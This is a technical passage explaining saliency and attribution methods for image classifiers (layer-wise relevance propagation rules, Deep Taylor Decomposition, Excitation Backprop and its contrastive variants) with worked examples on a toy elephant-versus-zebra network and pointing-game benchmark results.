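Bach and colleagues write β with the opposite sign, so their condition is α + β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1 in the convention used here, the hidden neurons again receive −3 and 6, because each supplies the only contribution of its sign. The −3 becomes (−3, −3, 3), because the two positive contributions split twice −3 equally and the negative one receives the opposite of −3. By the same rule, the 6 becomes (−6, 6, 6). Adding the two gives the map (−9, 3, 9), which again sums to 3.

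Setting β to 0 gives the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions. Excitation Backprop, from 2016, uses the same division, derived from a probabilistic argument. Maps from the z+ rule contain no evidence against the class, and the rule needs a positive score to start from. In the picture without a trunk, (2, 3, 0), the elephant score is −2, and the z+ rule assigns all of it to the legs, the only evidence for an elephant in the picture. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn of this sign reversal for αβ rules in general.

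The γ rule replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is the positive part of w. This gives positive contributions more weight while keeping negative ones. The rule is the same as the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, makes maps more robust and brings them closer to Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all the orders in which inputs could be added.

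The table applies each rule to both layers of the small network.

| Rule | Share of R_j that goes to input i | Map for "elephant" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | z_ij / z_j | (−8, 4, 7) | 3 |
| ε = 1 | z_ij / (z_j ± ε) | (−4.1, 1.9, 3.6) | 1.3 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 z⁺_ij / z⁺_j − z⁻_ij / z⁻_j | (−9, 3, 9) | 3 |
| γ = 1 | a_i(w_ij + w⁺_ij) / Σ_i a_i(w_ij + w⁺_ij) | (−1.9, 2.1, 2.8) | 3 |
| z+ | z⁺_ij / z⁺_j | (0, 1.5, 1.5) | 3 |

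Four of these maps satisfy conservation, but they differ in whether they assign any relevance to the stripes and whether they assign more to the trunk than to the legs.

### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Montavon and colleagues thought that the choice among such rules had been mainly heuristic, and they tried to derive one. Their starting point is a first-order Taylor expansion, taken not at the picture x but at a root point x̃, a nearby input for which the score is zero:

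f(x) = Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) × (x_p − x̃_p) + higher-order terms

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one pixel. Ideally, the root point is the same picture with the object removed, so that x − x̃ contains only the object. The root point serves the same purpose as the baseline in Integrated Gradients, except that each picture has its own.

Finding such a point for a whole network is slow, and Bach and colleagues note that the search can end at an image that looks the same as the original, which explains nothing. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore expands each neuron separately. A single ReLU neuron is a simple function of its inputs, so its root points are easy to find.

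The second hidden neuron, ReLU(−a1 + a2 + 2a3), has the value 2 at (2, 2, 1). If its inputs come from a ReLU layer, they cannot be negative, so the root point cannot have negative coordinates either. Montavon and colleagues find the root point by leaving the inputs with negative weights unchanged and scaling down those with positive weights until the neuron reaches zero. Here, halving them is enough, which gives (2, 1, 0.5). The difference from the actual input is (0, 1, 0.5), and multiplying by the weights gives (0, 1, 1). The neuron's value of 2 is therefore split equally between legs and trunk, as it would be under the z+ rule.

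In the general case, if t is the fraction removed from each input with a positive weight, each such input i receives t z⁺_ij. These amounts must add up to R_j, so t = R_j / Σ_i z⁺_ij. Input i therefore receives (z⁺_ij / Σ_i z⁺_ij) R_j, which is the z+ rule.

The derivation requires biases to be zero or negative, because a neuron with a positive bias may have no root among the permitted inputs. It also treats a neuron's relevance as a function of its own inputs, but in a deep network that relevance depends on other neurons too. Under the z+ rule, for example, the second hidden neuron receives the whole elephant score, 3h2 − h1, which also depends on h1. Montavon and colleagues handle this with a "relevance model", an assumed function with the structure of the one-layer case, so the derivation of the z+ rule is exact for one layer and approximate for the rest.

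Other kinds of input lead to other root points and so to other rules. If inputs can take any value, relevance divides in proportion to the squared weights (the w² rule). Pixels lie between a lowest value l and a highest value h, and the matching rule, called z^B or the box rule, divides relevance in proportion to

z_ij − l_i w⁺_ij − h_i w⁻_ij

For a positive weight, this is the weight times the pixel's distance above the minimum. For a negative weight, it is the size of the weight times the pixel's distance below the maximum. Neither product can be negative, and a black pixel coded as zero can now receive relevance. If the inputs of the small network could range from 0 to 3, the second hidden neuron's relevance would divide in the ratio 1:2:2. The stripes would get a share because they could have been stronger. Such a rule could in principle mark the missing stroke in a handwritten 3.

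Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on a network with 400 hidden neurons. Each picture showed two handwritten digits, one of which was always a distractor from 4 to 9. The network was trained to output 100 if the other digit was from 0 to 3, and 0 if it was not. All the methods put most of the relevance on the right digit. Squared gradients also marked the empty border of the picture, and a Taylor expansion of the whole network lost a large part of the score. The w² rule conserved the score, but its maps were blurred and not perfectly aligned with the strokes. The box rule's maps were also blurred, but they were complete and well aligned. The network had a single hidden layer and its biases could not be positive, so the test confirms the theory where its assumptions hold.

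### Layers that the rules do not fit

All these rules assume that a neuron adds up weighted inputs and then applies a function to the sum. Some layers do something else. Local renormalisation, common in image networks of the time, divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the squares of its neighbours:

y_k = x_k / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^c

One way out is to ignore the division and pass the relevance straight through. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, used a first-order Taylor expansion instead. The neuron being normalised keeps the sign of its relevance, and neighbours that suppress it can receive relevance of the opposite sign, in proportion to the square of their activation. (Products of two signals, as in an LSTM's gates, in transformers and in the state-space model Mamba, later needed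 rules of their own.)

The two treatments were compared using a form of deletion curve in which random colours replace the deleted parts of the image, so a smaller area under the curve is better. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the expansion lowered the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with the ε rule and from 56.13 to 53.82 with α = 2, β = 1. On ImageNet, the expansion lowered the area by about 27 and 36 points for the two smaller values of ε, and made almost no difference to the αβ rules.

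With the expansion in place, the same experiment ranked the rules in the same order on ImageNet and a collection of scenes. From best to worst, they were ε = 1, ε = 0.01, ε = 100, the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, and the z+ rule, which is the one with a derivation. The test may account for part of this ranking, since deletion tends to favour sharp maps and the αβ rules give smooth ones. Still, a rule that stays close to gradient times input beat the z+ rule by a wide margin on a measure of faithfulness.

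During inference, batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each activation, so it can be merged with an adjacent layer without changing what the network computes. Merging can still change the LRP map. Suppose batch normalisation subtracts 3 from an activation of 1, and the next weight is −1. If the layers are kept separate, the contribution is (−2)(−1) = 2, so the z+ rule assigns relevance to this input. If they are merged, the weight multiplies the original activation and the 3 is added to the bias. The contribution is then −1, and the z+ rule assigns this input no relevance. LRP therefore violates implementation invariance, a condition that Integrated Gradients meets.

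*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) rewrites the network in a standard form before LRP runs. In its supplement, Pahde (2023) merges the batch normalisation layers of one architecture into the convolution at the start of the next block, except the last, which is merged into the fully connected layer after it. Using a standard form makes maps comparable between networks, though the choice of form is still a convention.

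### Different rules at different depths

Early applications used one rule throughout the network, and the best choice seemed to vary with the architecture. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, while the z+ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Practitioners then began to mix rules. They usually use the ε rule with a small ε (or the basic rule) in the fully connected layers near the output, an αβ rule in the convolutional layers, and either the box rule or a "flat" rule at the input. The flat rule spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its receptive field.

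In the small network, using the z+ rule in both layers gives (0, 1.5, 1.5) for "elephant" and (2, 2, 0) for "zebra", so in each map the legs count as much as the animal's own feature. Using the basic rule at the output and the z+ rule below gives (−1.5, 1.5, 3) and (3, 2, −1), so the animal's own feature counts more than the legs. The basic rule keeps the negative weights at the output layer, where evidence for one class counts against another. Nearly cancelling contributions make maps noisy in lower layers, so the z+ rule helps there by discarding the negative weights.

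Kohlbrenner and colleagues observed that people had judged such mixtures only by eye, and they set out to measure the benefit. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, and CaffeNet on about 10,000 pictures from the Pascal VOC 2007 collection. The VOC pictures often contain several kinds of object, so computing a map for each class present gave about 15,000 measurements. For each map they calculated the fraction of all positive relevance that fell inside the object's bounding box:

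μ = R_in / R_tot

A second version multiplies μ by the ratio of image area to box area, so that success on small objects counts for more. If half the positive relevance falls in a box that covers a quarter of the image, μ is 0.5 and the weighted score is 2.

They concluded that mixtures of rules localise objects and separate classes better than uniform rules. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the uniform basic and z+ rules and guided backpropagation each marked much the same areas whichever animal was chosen, while the mixtures marked different areas for each. Using an αβ rule in the upper layers was enough to stop the map from localising the object. Extending the flat rule to higher layers made the map coarser, going from patches of fur to a blob much like a class activation map when the rule covered the whole convolutional part.

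They also concluded that mixtures better represent the model's reasoning, which also assumes that the networks rely on the object. To test this, they covered either the object or everything else with the mean colour. The class score fell more when they covered the object, most clearly for small objects. This is better support than most localisation studies offer, but it shows only that the object matters more than the background on average, whereas μ penalises any positive relevance on the background, even where the classifier did use the background.

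Using different rules in different layers has since become routine. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε rule in the classification layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers for images of tissue. For convolutional networks that process text, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports good results from the ε rule with a small ε. The tissue study set ε to 1, while the default in Julia-XAI's software documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*, is one millionth. The effect of either value depends on the size of the network's activations.

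Faithfulness scores do not always help with the choice. On Pascal VOC 2012, *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* found that one correlation-based score was very low, and zero for some models, because the networks were robust to the perturbations.

### Relative LRP and residual connections

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, want to remove both the mixing and the settings. They trace the trouble to division by small sums. It was worst in ResNet-50, a residual network, whose blocks add their input to their output through a "skip connection". With the ε rule, the effect of the small denominators accumulated over the network until the numbers overflowed. Only an ε above 1 prevented this, and it produced bad maps. The γ rule also did badly.

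Their rule, R-LRP, drops the division. Apart from constants that depend on the size of the layers, an input receives

R_i = a_i Σ_j w_ij R_j

where the basic rule would have R_j / z_j in place of R_j. In a residual block, they also rescale the relevance in each of the two branches so that its total at the bottom of the block matches its total at the top. Without this, one branch swamps the other and leaves artefacts in the map. The rescaling does bring back a division at the skip connections, as they acknowledge.

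Nyiri and Gibaru say that R-LRP still conserves relevance up to a factor, but the factor differs from neuron to neuron. For "zebra" in the small network, the hidden neurons have relevances of 6 and −2, which sum to the score of 4. R-LRP multiplies each neuron's relevance by its activation before passing it down, so the first neuron passes down 18 and the second −4, for a total of 14. Strongly active neurons therefore gain influence at every layer. Rescaling the finished map cannot undo this, and the map's values can no longer be read as points of the score.

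The measured gains are still large. Nyiri and Gibaru kept only the highest-ranked inputs of each image, set the rest to zero and measured how often the network was still right. For a cat-versus-dog classifier based on VGG-16, keeping 15% of the inputs gave an accuracy of 0.81 with R-LRP and 0.62 with the next best rule. R-LRP also outperformed the other methods tested on 2,000 images from a synthetic version of ImageNet, with VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

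This test is a form of insertion on a plain canvas, which can create misleading shapes. A bigger weakness is that it compares R-LRP only with single rules applied throughout the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had already found that approach inferior to a mixture of rules, so the results don't show whether R-LRP improves on ordinary practice.

Another rival, the αβ rule with both parameters set to one half in Bach and colleagues' notation, was even weaker. In a picture that Nyiri and Gibaru use to illustrate localisation with VGG-16, 35% of its top-ranked pixels fell on the object, compared with 87% for R-LRP. That setting gives positive relevance to inputs that inhibit a neuron. For the second hidden neuron of the small network, it would give the stripes, which inhibit that neuron, twice as much relevance as the legs or the trunk.

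## Excitation Backprop, 2016

The z+ rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only, also follows from research on how people and other primates attend to one part of a scene. *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning* (Tsotsos, Culhane and colleagues, 1995) proposed Selective Tuning, a model of how a visual system selects part of an image and routes information about it through its layers. Zhang and colleagues adapted this model to ordinary image classifiers and called the result Excitation Backprop (EB).

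### From a single winner to a probability

Selective Tuning is motivated by the coarseness of high layers, where a strong response shows that something is present but not exactly where it is. Tsotsos, Liu and colleagues (2005) argue in *Attending to visual motion* that a forward pass alone cannot recover the position, and that finding it requires a search back down through the layers.

The search begins with a competition across the whole top layer to find the unit with the strongest response. The winner's direct inputs then compete, which selects the strongest region inside its receptive field. The model inhibits the connections that do not contribute to the winner and repeats the procedure at each lower layer, down to the earliest. Afterward, the winning unit at the top responds as it would if the attended object stood alone on a blank field. To find the next object, the model inhibits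 the connections that survived and searches again.

The winner can be a single unit or a region. One unit suppresses another only if their responses differ by more than a threshold, so neighbours with nearly equal responses can win together. Every position is still either inside or outside the selected region. Zhang and colleagues wanted a graded map that could show small differences between top-down signals, so they made the choice of winner probabilistic.

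A strict winner-take-all search can discard useful evidence. In the small network, if the trunk's activation falls from 1 to 0.9, the legs contribute 2 to the second hidden neuron and the trunk contributes 1.8. The search then keeps the legs and discards the trunk, although the trunk is the only feature in the picture specific to the elephant. Choosing the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the contributions, gives the legs a 53% chance of being chosen and the trunk a 47% chance.

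*STNet* (Biparva and Tsotsos, 2017) applied deterministic selection to convolutional networks. For each winning neuron, it first keeps the largest positive contributions, just enough to outweigh the negative ones. In a convolutional layer, it then narrows these to one connected region, chosen for its size and strength. It divides the signal within that region in proportion to the contributions, as Excitation Backprop does, but over far fewer inputs. On GoogleNet the two methods' bounding boxes were about equally accurate, so the extra selection gained little there. *Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention and Saliency Detection*, by Cao, Huang and colleagues, used another idea from neurobiology and let neighbouring positions suppress one another during an ordinary gradient pass.

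### A random walk down the network

Zhang and colleagues assume that a neuron's response is never negative, which is true of ReLU networks. They also assume that each neuron detects some visual feature and that its response rises with the confidence of the detection. They base this second assumption on earlier work, which found that neurons in low layers detect edges and colours and those in high layers detect objects and body parts.

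They call a connection excitatory if its weight is zero or positive, and inhibitory if its weight is negative. Suppose neuron j has won. The probability that its input i wins next is

P(i | j) = a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj

where k runs over the excitatory inputs of j. An inhibitory input has probability zero, because with non-negative activations it can only lower j's response. In this formula, the weight represents the feature that neuron j expects and the activation represents how strongly that feature is present.

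A neuron can win by way of any neuron above it, so its marginal winning probability (MWP) is a sum over these routes:

P(i) = Σ_j P(i | j) P(j)

The recursion starts from the top-down signal, a probability distribution over the outputs that usually assigns 1 to the chosen class. In the small network, only the second hidden neuron has an excitatory connection to the "elephant" output, so it wins with probability 1. Its excitatory inputs are legs, which contribute 2 × 1, and trunk, which contributes 1 × 2, so the MWP map for stripes, legs and trunk is (0, ½, ½).

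These steps amount to a random walk that starts at an output, moves down one layer at a time and stops at the bottom. In mathematical terms, it is an absorbing Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one and which eventually enters a state it cannot leave. If Q holds the probabilities of moving between neurons above the bottom layer, the chain's fundamental matrix is

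N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Each entry of N gives the expected number of visits to one neuron by a walker that starts at another. A feedforward network has no loops, so the walker can visit each neuron at most once. The expected number of visits therefore equals the probability of a visit, which is the MWP. Multiplying N by the probabilities of stepping into the bottom layer gives the probability of ending at each bottom neuron.

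The layer-by-layer recursion gives the same numbers without building this matrix. The Markov-chain interpretation is useful because it shows that the MWP is a linear function of the top-down signal. For example, a signal split equally between "elephant" and "zebra" gives (¼, ½, ¼), the average of their separate maps (0, ½, ½) and (½, ½, 0).

The recursion takes five matrix operations for a whole layer. The table shows them for the step from the hidden neurons to the inputs, with the "elephant" signal. A is the vector of lower-layer activations, W is the matrix of weights between the layers, and P is the vector of MWPs in the upper layer.

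| Step | Operation | Small network, "elephant" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set negative weights to zero to get W⁺ | stripes (1, 0), legs (1, 1), trunk (0, 2) |
| 2 | X = W⁺ᵀA | (4, 4) |
| 3 | Y = P divided by X, entry by entry | (0, ¼) |
| 4 | Z = W⁺Y | (0, ¼, ½) |
| 5 | Multiply A by Z, entry by entry | (0, ½, ½) |

Step 2 is an ordinary forward operation and step 4 is an ordinary backward one, so software for training networks already contains both. If X is zero for some neuron, the rule passes nothing down from it. This can happen to a hidden neuron that is active only because of a positive bias, and the map then sums to less than 1.

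### Other layers, and why the pass stops before the pixels

ReLU and max-pooling layers need no new rule. Only one input of each unit can win, so the signal travels as in ordinary backpropagation. Inactive neurons never win, because a neuron's activation is a factor in its probability of winning. Average pooling is a layer with equal positive weights, so its inputs share the signal in proportion to their activations.

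Zhang and colleagues pass the signal straight through local renormalisation layers. Binder and colleagues found that this worked worse than a Taylor expansion for most of the LRP rules they tried.

Image networks of the time subtracted the average pixel value from the input, which made many pixels negative and violated the assumption of non-negative responses. Excitation Backprop therefore stops at an intermediate convolutional layer, sums the probabilities across channels at each position, and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image. The second assumption would not hold for pixels either, since a brighter pixel is not a more confident detection. LRP handles the final step to the pixels with its box rule.

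Some activation functions, such as tanh, can also take negative values in the middle of a network. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues replace the activation a_i with a_i + λ, where λ is the function's lowest value, and claim that the sum is never negative. For tanh, λ is −1, so adding it makes every term negative. The minus signs cancel in the division, but when the weights are equal, neurons with lower activations get more of the signal. For example, activations of 0.5 and −0.5 give terms of −0.5 and −1.5, so the neuron with the lower activation gets three quarters of the signal.

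Subtracting λ gives 1.5 and 0.5, so the neuron with the higher activation gets three quarters, which must be the intention. Even then, a neuron with an activation of zero receives a share, although it contributed nothing to the forward pass. Both points matter for LSTMs, whose outputs can be negative.

### The same map as the z+ rule

Putting the two formulas for Excitation Backprop together gives the z+ rule, with probabilities in place of relevances:

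P(i) = Σ_j (a_i w⁺_ij / Σ_k a_k w⁺_kj) P(j)

The two methods differ only in the value they assign to the chosen output, which is 1 for Excitation Backprop and the score f(x) for LRP. Both recursions are linear, so each neuron's relevance is f(x) times its MWP. The z+ map for "elephant" was (0, 1.5, 1.5), and dividing it by the score of 3 gives the MWPs (0, ½, ½). This equality holds down to the layer where Excitation Backprop stops, as long as both methods leave out biases and treat normalisation layers the same way.

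Because of this equality, results for one method also apply to the other. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore provides a second justification for Excitation Backprop, with the same restrictions as before. The z+ rule came last in Binder and colleagues' deletion test, which is also evidence against Excitation Backprop, to the extent that the test is fair to smooth maps.

The different starting value matters when the score is negative. In the picture without a trunk, (2, 3, 0), the z+ rule assigns the elephant score of −2 to the legs, while Excitation Backprop gives them a probability of 1. Excitation Backprop therefore avoids a map with reversed signs, but its map would look the same if the legs had produced a high score for "elephant". An MWP map shows how the excitatory evidence is distributed, but not how much there is.

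### Subtracting "not elephant"

The MWP map for "elephant" in the photograph of a zebra and an elephant covered both animals. Similarly, in the small network, the legs win as often as the trunk. To remove what the two classes share, Zhang and colleagues add a virtual dual unit for each output. The dual has the same inputs as the original unit but with every weight negated, so the dual of an elephant detector detects "not elephant". Subtracting the dual's map from the original gives the contrastive MWP (c-MWP), known as cEB in the video literature.

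The dual of the elephant output has weights of 1 and −3. Its only excitatory input is the first hidden neuron, which has stripes and legs as its own excitatory inputs, so the dual's map is (½, ½, 0). The difference is

(0, ½, ½) − (½, ½, 0) = (−½, 0, ½)

Setting negative values to zero gives (0, 0, ½), which marks only the trunk.

Linearity makes a second full backward pass unnecessary. Let P₀ be the top-down signal, P₁ the matrix of winning probabilities for the top layer, P̄₁ the same matrix for the dual units, and P₂, P₃ and so on the matrices for the layers below, which the two maps share. Then

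C − C̄ = P₀ (P₁ − P̄₁) P₂ ⋯ P_{n−1}

A single subtraction just below the output is therefore enough. In the small network it leaves −1 on the first hidden neuron and 1 on the second, and the usual rule carries these values down. The truncation has to come at the end, because setting the −1 to zero at the hidden layer would bring back the plain map.

In LRP's terms, contrast applies the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 1 at the top layer and the z+ rule below it. Since α − β is 0 instead of 1, the values sum to zero before truncation. Kohlbrenner and colleagues later favoured similar mixtures of rules. Contrast still leaves out inhibitory connections below the top layer. For example, the trunk also raises the elephant score by suppressing the first hidden neuron, which counts against "elephant", but neither the plain map nor the contrastive one includes this effect.

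Contrast does not help every kind of map. Zhang and colleagues tried it on three earlier methods:

- For gradient magnitudes, negating the top weights changes only the signs, so the two maps are identical and the difference is blank.
- For CAM, the dual map is the negative of the original, so subtraction doubles every value and the highest point stays where it was.
- For the deconvnet, contrast improved the maps, but because this method is not linear it needed two backward passes and a separate normalisation.

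### What a contrastive map leaves out

An MWP map and its dual normally both sum to 1, so their difference is positive somewhere unless they are identical. Zhang and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the contrastive map is never blank without reason. But it also means that a class usually gets a non-blank map even when the picture contains no object of that class. For the picture without a trunk, the plain map for "elephant" is (0, 1, 0) and the dual is (0.4, 0.6, 0), so the contrastive map gives the legs 0.4, even though the elephant score is −2.

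In the original picture, the contrastive map has the opposite fault and assigns zero to the legs. Setting the legs themselves to zero lowers the elephant score from 3 to −1 and the zebra score from 4 to 2, so "elephant" goes from one point behind "zebra" to three points behind. The legs therefore support "elephant" both absolutely and relative to "zebra", and their zero in the map does not mean that they had no effect.

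The same caution applies to the photograph. The contrastive map highlights the elephant much more clearly, but it would also remove any evidence on the zebra's body that the network used, if that evidence supported "elephant" and "not elephant" equally.

The subtraction can remove too much when the object is large. Zhang and colleagues found that c-MWP usually highlights only an object's most discriminative part, and they got better bounding boxes around dominant objects with plain MWP.

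The evidence for a label sometimes lies outside the object it names. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on six million stock photographs to predict about 18,000 tags. In a picture of two adults and a child, the network's map for "father" fell mostly on the child. They suggested that the network's concept of a father depends strongly on the presence of a child.

### The link with class activation maps

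The 2018 journal version of the Excitation Backprop paper adds a theoretical connection between contrastive maps and CAM. The connection is easy to derive for the networks that CAM was designed for, where the map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y). Separating the positive weights from the negative ones splits this into a map of support, U(x, y), minus a map of opposition, V(x, y):

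CAM = U − V

Excitation Backprop ignores negative weights, so it turns U into a probability map by dividing it by its total over all positions, U_tot. The dual unit does the same with V. Therefore

c-MWP = U / U_tot − V / V_tot

before truncation. Both methods subtract opposition from support, but contrast first scales the two maps to the same total. The two results are proportional when U_tot and V_tot are equal, which, without a bias, happens when the class score is zero.

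The earlier three-cell strip, with a zebra on the left and an elephant on the right, had a class activation map of (−3, 2, 6) for "elephant". Its support map is (0, 3, 6), with a total of 9, and its opposition map is (3, 1, 0), with a total of 4. The contrastive map is

(0, 3, 6)/9 − (3, 1, 0)/4 ≈ (−0.75, 0.08, 0.67)

The right-hand cell counts three times as much as the middle one in CAM and eight times as much in the contrastive map. When the score is positive, support exceeds opposition, so scaling them to the same total gives opposition more weight than it has in the network. This is consistent with c-MWP's tendency to shrink to the most discriminative part of an object. When the score is negative, the scaling gives support extra weight instead, so an absent class still gets a map with positive values.

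### Contrast in Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

MWP maps are rescaled z+ maps, so LRP with the z+ rule should have the same trouble with shared evidence. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that it did when they applied the box rule to the first convolutional layer and the z+ rule to the layers above it in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For a given picture, the maps for the three most probable classes were almost identical to each other and to a map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred.

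They considered whether the first-order approximation in Deep Taylor Decomposition caused the failure to separate classes, and proved that under its assumptions the higher-order terms lead to the same rules. They instead argued that the pattern of active ReLUs and max-pooling choices determines which pixels can receive relevance, and that this pattern is the same for every class. That cannot be the whole reason, because their remedy sends its signals through the same ReLUs and pooling layers and still separates the classes. Later work traced the problem to the multiplication of many non-negative matrices in a deep network.

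The remedy, contrastive LRP, computes a second map for a "dual concept" and subtracts it:

R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual)

Gu and colleagues tried two versions of the dual. CLRP1 spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes. CLRP2 uses the target's own output with its weights negated, following Zhang and colleagues. In both versions the dual starts with the same score as the target, and conservation keeps the two totals equal, so the maps need no normalisation before the subtraction. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) repeats this definition of the method.

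If the score is positive, CLRP2 equals c-MWP multiplied by the score at every layer down to the one where Excitation Backprop stops. In the small network, CLRP2 gives (0, 0, 1.5). CLRP1 gives the same result there because "zebra" is the only other class and its output has the same excitatory input as the elephant's dual.

In photographs of zebras and elephants, both versions marked only the chosen animal, while plain LRP marked both animals. Both versions also did better than plain LRP in a stricter form of the pointing game. To test the maps by perturbation, Gu and colleagues replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch around each map's highest point with the dataset average and measured the drop in activation for the correct class, where a larger drop is better.

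| Map | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

On AlexNet, contrast increased the drop by at least a quarter. On VGG-16, the gain over plain LRP was about 4% to 5%. Guided backpropagation beat every other method there, even though it separates classes poorly. The test is a weak check on class sensitivity because the correct class is usually the most prominent object in an ImageNet picture, so a map can do well by highlighting that object regardless of which class the map is meant to explain.

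Contrast can also distinguish between hidden neurons. Gu and colleagues took eight active neurons from the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, for an image the network classified as a toyshop. LRP gave almost the same map for all eight. With CLRP2, the maps for different neurons highlighted the toy lion, the gorilla, the monkey and other animals, and covering a neuron's highest-ranked patch usually reduced that neuron's activation more than it reduced the others'. CLRP1 was not useful here, because the other neurons in a hidden layer do not represent the opposite of the chosen one.

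### Penalising the likely rivals

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, objected that CLRP1 spreads its penalty evenly across the non-target classes. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, a zebra clearly visible in the picture receives the same 1/999 of the penalty as a class that is absent from it. In a toy network they built, penalties from two other classes cancelled all the relevance of a neuron that strongly supported the target, so the map marked the wrong input.

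Their method, SGLRP, sets the penalties by how probable the network considers each rival. It starts from the derivative of the target's softmax probability p_t with respect to each class score, which is

- p_t (1 − p_t) for the target
- −p_t p_n for every other class n

These values sum to zero because the probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p_t. Below the output, SGLRP uses the same rules as contrastive LRP. Suppose a three-class network gives "elephant" 60%, "zebra" 39% and "teapot" 1%. CLRP1 divides the penalty equally between "zebra" and "teapot". SGLRP starts with 0.24 on "elephant", −0.234 on "zebra" and −0.006 on "teapot", so about 97% of the penalty goes to "zebra".

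One drawback is that the map's values are no longer in units of the class score. The starting values also shrink as the network becomes more certain. At a probability of 99.9%, the target class starts with about 0.001, so the map must be rescaled to be visible.

Iwana and colleagues compared the methods using VGG-16 and 50,000 ImageNet images, masking a patch 1 to 9 pixels across at each method's highest point. When the target was the correct class, masking SGLRP's highest point reduced the probability of that class more than masking LRP's or CLRP1's did at every patch size. Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better than SGLRP for patches of 5 pixels or more. SGLRP also scored highest among the LRP methods in a version of the pointing game.

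They then repeated the masking test with the second most probable class as the target. This tests class sensitivity better because the map should exclude the main object. SGLRP did best at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM did worse than even CLRP1. Masking the peak of the plain LRP map made the second class more probable, so the peak probably lay on the top class's object.

The second test somewhat favours SGLRP because it measures softmax probability, the quantity that SGLRP differentiates. Simonyan and colleagues had avoided this quantity because it also depends on the scores of rival classes. The comparison also omits c-MWP and CLRP2, so it shows that weighting the rival classes by probability works better than weighting them evenly, but leaves open whether it works better than negating the weights.

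SGLRP did poorly when the target filled the whole picture and when it was a minor part of it, as with "chocolate sauce", where the penalties from other classes overwhelmed the target. In its most striking success, on a picture labelled "spider web", SGLRP removed almost all of the spider from the map. This isolated the web well, but the result is hard to interpret because a network may recognise webs partly by the spiders on them, and penalising "spider" would hide this.

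## The pointing game and later localisation tests

Side-by-side maps of a zebra and an elephant show that contrast can work, but they don't measure how often. Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game to count successes over tens of thousands of images. It became one of the most common tests of saliency maps, and later work extended it to video, where the point has to fall in the right frames or on the right action.

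### The 2016 protocol

The pointing game needs a trained classifier and images in which people have marked the objects. For each class marked in an image, a program computes the saliency map for that class and finds the position of its maximum. A position on any instance of the class is a hit, and any other position is a miss. Accuracy is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for each class and then averaged over classes, so a common class such as "person" counts no more than a rare one.

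Because the annotators supply the label, the result does not depend on whether the network would have classified the picture correctly, and only classes present in the picture are tested. The pointing game therefore cannot reveal that contrastive maps usually mark something even when the class is absent. The score also does not depend on how much of the object a map covers, or on whether a map for the elephant has a second peak on the zebra that is almost as high.

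The images came from the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set and the COCO validation set. The VOC set has 4,952 images, with a box around each object. The COCO set has 40,137 images, many of which contain several of its 80 classes, and its annotations follow the outline of each object. A point on the grass well below an elephant's belly can therefore be a hit in VOC and a miss in COCO.

Zhang and colleagues enlarged every target by a margin of 15 pixels, mainly to be fair to CAM. When the shorter side of a picture is 224 pixels, CAM's map has only 7 cells along that side, each 32 pixels wide, so the centre of the correct cell can be 16 pixels from the object. The margin helps most with small objects. An object 30 pixels square becomes a target 60 pixels square, with four times the area.

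Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so the paper includes a baseline that always points at the centre of the picture. It scores 69.5% on VOC and 27.7% on COCO. These scores fall to 42.6% and 19.4% on a difficult subset, in which objects of the named class cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present.

The three networks were GoogleNet, VGG-16 and CNN-S, an improved version of AlexNet. Zhang and colleagues used versions trained on ImageNet and retrained only the output layer for each dataset. Excitation Backprop can stop at any convolutional layer, and they chose the layer for each network based on results on held-out images. They slightly blurred the gradient, deconvnet and LRP maps, which raised those methods' scores.

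### A tie without contrast

The table gives the results for GoogleNet, in per cent, with the full set first and the difficult subset second.

| Map | VOC 2007 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.5 / 42.6 | 27.7 / 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 / 61.4 | 42.6 / 36.3 |
| Deconvnet | 74.3 / 49.4 | 35.7 / 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 / 50.2 | 40.2 / 32.7 |
| CAM | 80.8 / 61.9 | 41.6 / 35.0 |
| MWP | 79.3 / 60.4 | 43.6 / 37.1 |
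| c-MWP | 85.1 / 72.3 | 53.8 / 48.3 |

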